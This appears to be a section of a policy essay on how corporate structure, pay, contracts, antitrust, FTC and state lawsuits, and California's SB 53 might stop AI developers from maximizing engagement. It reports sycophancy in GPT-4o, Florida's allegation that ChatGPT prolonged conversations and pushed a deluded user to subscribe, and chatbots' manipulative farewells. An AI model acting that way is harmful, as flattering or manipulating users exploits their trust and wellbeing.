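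In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court struck down measures by Craigslist's directors that diluted eBay's minority stake and deterred it from buying more shares. The court held that directors of an ordinary for-profit company cannot justify such defenses by a policy of deliberately not maximizing the company's value for its shareholders.

The court did not order Craigslist to charge for more listings. Newmark and Buckmaster still had most of the votes and ran the site as before, and eBay sold its shares back in 2015. Controlling owners can evidently keep a profitable product restrained for as long as they wish, but in an ordinary company they have trouble binding their successors. Directors of a public benefit corporation would have a better defense against a suit like eBay's, because they could point to the purpose in the charter.

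Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, had no controlling owner to protect it. In 2012 it became a certified B Corp, a label the nonprofit B Lab gives to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. Certification does not change a company's legal form, but B Lab required certified companies incorporated in Delaware to become public benefit corporations by a deadline. Etsy sold shares to the public in 2015. In 2017, under pressure from an activist hedge fund, its board replaced the chief executive and the company cut about a fifth of its staff. That November, the new management decided not to become a public benefit corporation, and the certification lapsed. B Lab could withdraw its label but had no power to make Etsy keep its commitments.

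Anthropic became a public benefit corporation, a step Etsy declined to take, before selling shares to the public. It also gave ordinary shareholders too few votes to replace the board.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's prospectus sets out five classes of stock with different voting rights.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
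| F | The seven founders, through a jointly owned company | 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters |
| A | The public and other investors | General matters, with one vote per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), summarizing a TechCrunch report, names four trustees: Neil Shah, formerly of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Ben Bernanke, a former US Federal Reserve chair; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty in October, and the trustees choose who joins them.

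The trust picks four of Anthropic's seven directors. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article carried by Bilanz, says the trust can also stop company decisions. But its stock lets it vote only on directors, so it would presumably have to act through them. If Anthropic started choosing models based on how often people came back, the trustees could not cancel a model's launch themselves, but they could question the directors they had appointed and replace those who allowed it.

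The trust also has a less secure hold on one of its four seats. 凤凰网科技 explains that when the trust names the "designated" director, or removes that person without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to a vote of employees. The trust can then freely fill only three of the seven seats, and employees decide whether it gets a majority of its own choosing. Employees may care more about Anthropic's mission than outside shareholders do, but many also own stock that would gain from faster growth.

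Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. That may not weaken its oversight of engagement, since a good board challenges managers on their sales targets.

An unfilled seat can weaken the trust more simply. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the company shortly before it listed, when one of the trust's four board seats was the only vacancy. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trust had the right to appoint a majority but had not fully used it.

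*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the listing, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, on terms Anthropic had not published. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust's designers had described the power of a large majority of shareholders as a check on the trustees, and they meant the required majority to rise as the trust gained power. loops found no such override in the October charter, so any override must have been in the trust's own agreement, which was not public. A rule that only insiders can read may restrain them, but it gives users little reason to believe a developer's promise.

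### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the change. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the company and the right to appoint and remove all its directors. In a memorandum with California, OpenAI agreed that the directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, on safety and security questions. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model.

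On those questions, the memorandum is stronger than public benefit corporation law because it puts the mission first instead of having directors weigh it against profit. It also involves a public official who can demand documents and go to court. Attorneys general supervise charities, so California's attorney general could act if the Foundation neglected its purpose.

But engagement is only partly a safety issue. If a new model fed users' delusions, the committee would have good grounds to stop it. A memo with a goal of 5% more daily users looks like ordinary business, where the directors may consider profit. The committee could argue that ChatGPT's dependence on return visits had led to the sycophantic GPT-4o, but it would have to do so before anyone was harmed.

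Critics complain that the OpenAI Foundation and the OpenAI company had nearly the same directors when the new structure began. The directors who approve a growth target for the company would then have to restrain themselves on the Foundation's behalf. OpenAI answers that the Foundation controls the company because it can appoint and dismiss the company's board. OpenAI also agreed that within a year at least two Foundation directors, including the chair of the safety committee, would not sit on that board.

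OpenAI's answer establishes that the Foundation could intervene, but not that the directors who sit on both boards have much reason to. Two independent directors can object and alert the attorney general, but they cannot outvote the others. The Foundation also has more to spend on good causes when the company's shares rise, just as Norway's sports clubs and charities benefit when Norsk Tipping's customers gamble more.

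### Paying for restraint

A board could pay managers to protect users. Suppose an executive can earn a $1 million bonus, with $600,000 tied to revenue and $400,000 tied to the share of users who are satisfied with the time they spend. A change that raises the revenue part by 10% and lowers the satisfaction part by 20% would add $60,000 to the bonus and subtract $80,000, so the executive should reject it. If the split were $800,000 for revenue and $200,000 for satisfaction, the same change would raise the bonus by $40,000.

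Such a formula covers only the bonus, and the board can rewrite it every year. An executive with $20 million in shares would gain $200,000 if the change raised the share price by 1%, far more than the $20,000 net loss in the first example. Pay tied to welfare therefore has to be large compared with an executive's shareholding, or the shares have to depend on the welfare measure too.

Facebook tried a loose version of this in 2019, when it changed its staff bonuses to reward progress on social problems and put less emphasis on growth. A year later, by Anna Stepanov's account, Zuckerberg still would not extend a ranking fix if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions (MSI), Facebook's engagement metric. The new bonuses may have influenced smaller decisions, but Zuckerberg, who set them, was free to ignore them in a large one.

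A contract with users is harder to ignore. OpenAI could write into its terms that subscribers get a month's refund if an independent auditor finds that it released a model mainly because doing so increased use. With 100 million subscribers paying at least $8 a month, one finding would cost at least $800 million. If a breach might bring in $150 million a year, OpenAI would have a financial reason to keep its word whenever the yearly chance of discovery was above about 19%. The penalty would grow with the number of subscribers. Free users have paid nothing to refund, so the contract would have to promise them a fixed sum or a period without ads.

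Schelling thought the power to be sued was valuable, but most online services write their terms of use to avoid lawsuits. Many terms cap damages at a small amount, let the company change them by giving notice, and require customers to take disputes to private arbitration individually. Few people will go to arbitration over a sum as small as $8. A serious refund clause would need automatic payment and a promise not to amend it for several years. Large business customers could bargain for such terms and for a right to inspect records, but a business buying a coding tool has little reason to ask about people's late-night chats with a chatbot.

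### When competition makes products more addictive

*Addictive Platforms* (Shota Ichihashi and Byung-Cheol Kim, 2023) presents a mathematical model of companies that earn money from people's attention. It gives a reason to doubt that competition would stop developers from maximizing engagement, even though users could leave an assistant that wastes their time.

Each company in the model first chooses how addictive to make its service. People then decide which services to join and how to divide their limited attention among them. A more addictive service is worth less to a person deciding whether to join, but once the person has joined, each extra minute is more attractive.

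Ichihashi and Kim show that when attention is scarce, more competition can reduce quality, because companies make their services more addictive to take users' time from rivals. Suppose someone has one free hour a day. A company with no rivals gets the whole hour anyway, so making its service more addictive would only lower the service's value. With two companies, each gets 30 minutes. If one becomes more addictive, it might get 40 minutes and leave its rival 20. The rival then copies it, both return to 30 minutes, and the user is left with two worse services.

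In the model, a developer whose service is less addictive than its rivals' loses users' time to them, even though its users would have preferred to join a market where every service was like its own. A cap on how long people can use each service can lead companies in the model to make their services less addictive, because they have less attention to win from each other. Companies that can charge for access may also choose to make their services less addictive, since people will pay more for a service that leaves them better off.

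The model fits a companion app or a video feed better than an assistant used to fix a spreadsheet. People choose a work tool mainly for how well it does the job, and competition on speed and accuracy helps them. The danger is greater in open-ended conversation, where users who want company are most likely to spend time. A free service funded by ads cannot use price to escape the pressure to maximize engagement, and Zoë Hitzig wants to change this part of the business.

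### Hitzig's alternatives to engagement-driven ads

Hitzig, the researcher who left OpenAI over its advertising, proposed three alternatives to advertising in *The New York Times* in February 2026. One is a surcharge on businesses that use AI for valuable work, which would pay for free or cheap access for everyone else. Similarly, American telephone companies already contribute to a fund that keeps service affordable in rural areas. To replace $3 billion a year in advertising, OpenAI would need a surcharge of about 6.4% on its other $47 billion of revenue. A rival without the surcharge could undercut OpenAI, so the arrangement would be much safer if the law required it of every large developer.

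Her second proposal accepts advertising but puts the use of personal data under binding, independent oversight. She compares this to German law, which gives workers up to half the seats on large companies' supervisory boards. User representatives could similarly see a growth target before managers acted on it. They would need a right to information as well as seats, because directors who see only slides edited by lawyers will miss what Instagram's leaders apparently missed.

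The third proposal would place users' data in a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act in users' interests. This would limit a developer's ability to profit from what people confide in it. It would do less to stop an AI companion from saying "one more thing" as a user leaves, because that reply needs no stored data.

### Agreements between rivals

If no company wants to limit engagement alone, several could agree to do it together. American antitrust law makes that risky, because competitors who agree to sell less of something usually harm their customers. Good intentions are not a sufficient defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that it could ban competitive bidding because low prices endangered public safety.

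A much closer example is the American broadcasters' association's television code, which limited how many minutes of advertising a station could show in an hour. Viewers presumably liked the limit, but it also restricted the supply of advertising time. The Justice Department sued in 1979, arguing that this kept prices up. In 1982 a federal judge ruled against one of the code's advertising rules, and the association gave up the restrictions.

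A joint cap on hours of chatbot use would face the same objection. A shared method of measuring whether users are satisfied with their time would be safer, since each developer could still decide what to do with the results. A common standard against manipulative farewells might also be safer, because it would limit a deceptive practice rather than the amount of service. Developers could ask the Justice Department for its view before signing an agreement.

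Developers could also ask a government to impose the same rule on all of them. Meta's settlement is similar in that it tightens the company's limits for teenagers if rivals accept comparable ones. The states negotiate each company's terms, so Meta does not have to make a private deal with TikTok.

### How a promise becomes enforceable

A company that makes a public promise gives regulators something to enforce. Under US law on deceptive practices, the FTC must show that a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, but it doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. The FTC also considers the overall impression a statement gives, so a literally true sentence can still be deceptive.

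That last point could matter for OpenAI's statement "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." OpenAI could reply that a target for daily users is not a target for time spent. The FTC could answer that ordinary readers took the sentence to mean OpenAI was not trying to get them to use ChatGPT more. The FTC would still need evidence of what people understood and of what OpenAI did.

On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. These demands, a kind of subpoena, give the agency a way to examine the companies' conduct. They cover documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). An agency spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and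 OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). On October 26, the day Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded that Anthropic executives testify (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

The reported demands do not mention engagement, but investigators who compare marketing with internal documents could check claims about time spent in the same way. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can get an order, often lasting 20 years, and then seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each breach. After a first case against a developer, the threat of these penalties would deter it from breaching the order.

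States can seek penalties immediately. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT's replies to prolong conversations and suggest new ones, because this brings in training data and more expensive subscriptions. One of its examples is Allan Brooks, who spent weeks believing he had made a mathematical breakthrough. Florida says ChatGPT told him he would need a paid subscription to develop it further, and he bought one.

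These are a plaintiff's allegations. The replies are on record, but the fact that a reply prolongs a conversation does not show why OpenAI's model produced it. Florida also treats sycophancy as a deliberate feature, whereas OpenAI has attributed the April 2025 episode to a training failure. In those passages, Florida does not quote OpenAI's promise about time spent. Using that promise, it could ask OpenAI's staff a simpler question, namely whether they ever chose a version of the model because people stayed longer.

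PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state wants up to $10,000 per violation, plus damages and the return of profits. At the maximum penalty, 15,000 violations would match the $150 million that OpenAI might gain in a year from breaking its promise. That number would be easy to reach if a court counted each misled Floridian, but almost impossible if it counted each misleading statement.

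More states have followed. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) called Kentucky's case against Character.AI the first state action against a chatbot, and reported in May that some companies were already changing their practices to prepare for investigations. On October 14, eight states, seven of them with Republican attorneys general, sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win people's trust and then abused that trust. OpenAI replied with a list of safeguards that included break reminders. If it has measured how much those reminders reduce use, the states can now ask a judge to order it to disclose the results.

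### Whether California's SB 53 offers a model

Under deception law, the kind at issue in the case over Instagram's break reminder, a developer is safest saying nothing. OpenAI left its statement about time spent out of later posts, and Anthropic's prospectus did not repeat the company's promise about ads. A lawyer would have recommended both omissions, but neither proves that lawyers were involved.

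California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most powerful AI models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, though the law excuses statements that were made in good faith and reasonable at the time. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and the law protects employees who report certain dangers.

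The law's definition of catastrophic risk is far too narrow to include engagement. A similar law could require each large developer to publish:

1. which measures of use it rewards in training, uses to choose between versions or sets as targets for staff;
2. which measures of users' welfare it collects, and what it does when they conflict with use;
3. any change to these policies, with reasons, within 30 days.

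A developer could still pursue daily users under this law, but it would have to admit doing so. The third duty would have applied to a change like WhatsApp's from "no ads" to "no third-party banner ads". Protection for employees could matter more than the attorney general's own inquiries, since it was staff who told reporters about OpenAI's "Code Orange".

Companies might respond with frameworks so vague that nobody could break them. A legislature can reduce that risk by prescribing the questions a framework must answer, as the list does, instead of asking for general principles. Such a law could not stop a developer from openly choosing a worse policy. SB 53 had been in force for nearly eight weeks when Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and the law lets a company weaken its framework if it discloses the change. The fine would also have to be much larger. A $1 million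 penalty is less than 1% of the $150 million that a breach might earn OpenAI in a year, so even certain detection would not deter the company unless courts found many violations.

### The free-speech objection to design rules

In the United States, rules that go beyond disclosure and regulate how chatbots are designed face a First Amendment objection. Because chatbots produce words, developers can argue that a law forbidding certain farewell messages restricts protected speech, much as a law telling a publisher what it may print would.

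Courts have not settled how far this argument goes. In 2024 the Supreme Court treated a platform's choice of posts under its own content standards as protected expression. It did not decide whether feeds that respond only to users' behavior are protected too. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that Character.AI's output was protected speech. That September an appeals court let California enforce most of a law restricting addictive feeds for minors, but blocked its rule on hiding like counts because it singled out a particular kind of content.

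Meta nonetheless agreed in its 2026 settlement not to show minors the number of likes on posts. A consent judgment can include a restriction that a legislature might be unable to impose by statute, because the company agrees to it. But a state first needs a claim strong enough to get the company to negotiate.

Deception law is much less open to constitutional challenge, because the First Amendment does not protect false commercial claims. Governments can also require companies to disclose plain facts about their products, though in 2024 an appeals court blocked a California law that required social media companies to explain their policies on subjects such as hate speech. A list of a developer's target metrics is closer to a plain fact than an explanation of what a company considers hateful.

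The design rules that are safest legally are the hardest to check. Anyone with an account can test whether a chatbot breaks a ban on manipulative farewells, but a regulator would have to judge the meaning of the chatbot's words. A ban on rewarding a chatbot in training for users' return visits is easier to defend as a rule about conduct, because it covers what the company does, whatever the chatbot then writes. But only someone with access to the training records could tell whether the developer had obeyed it.
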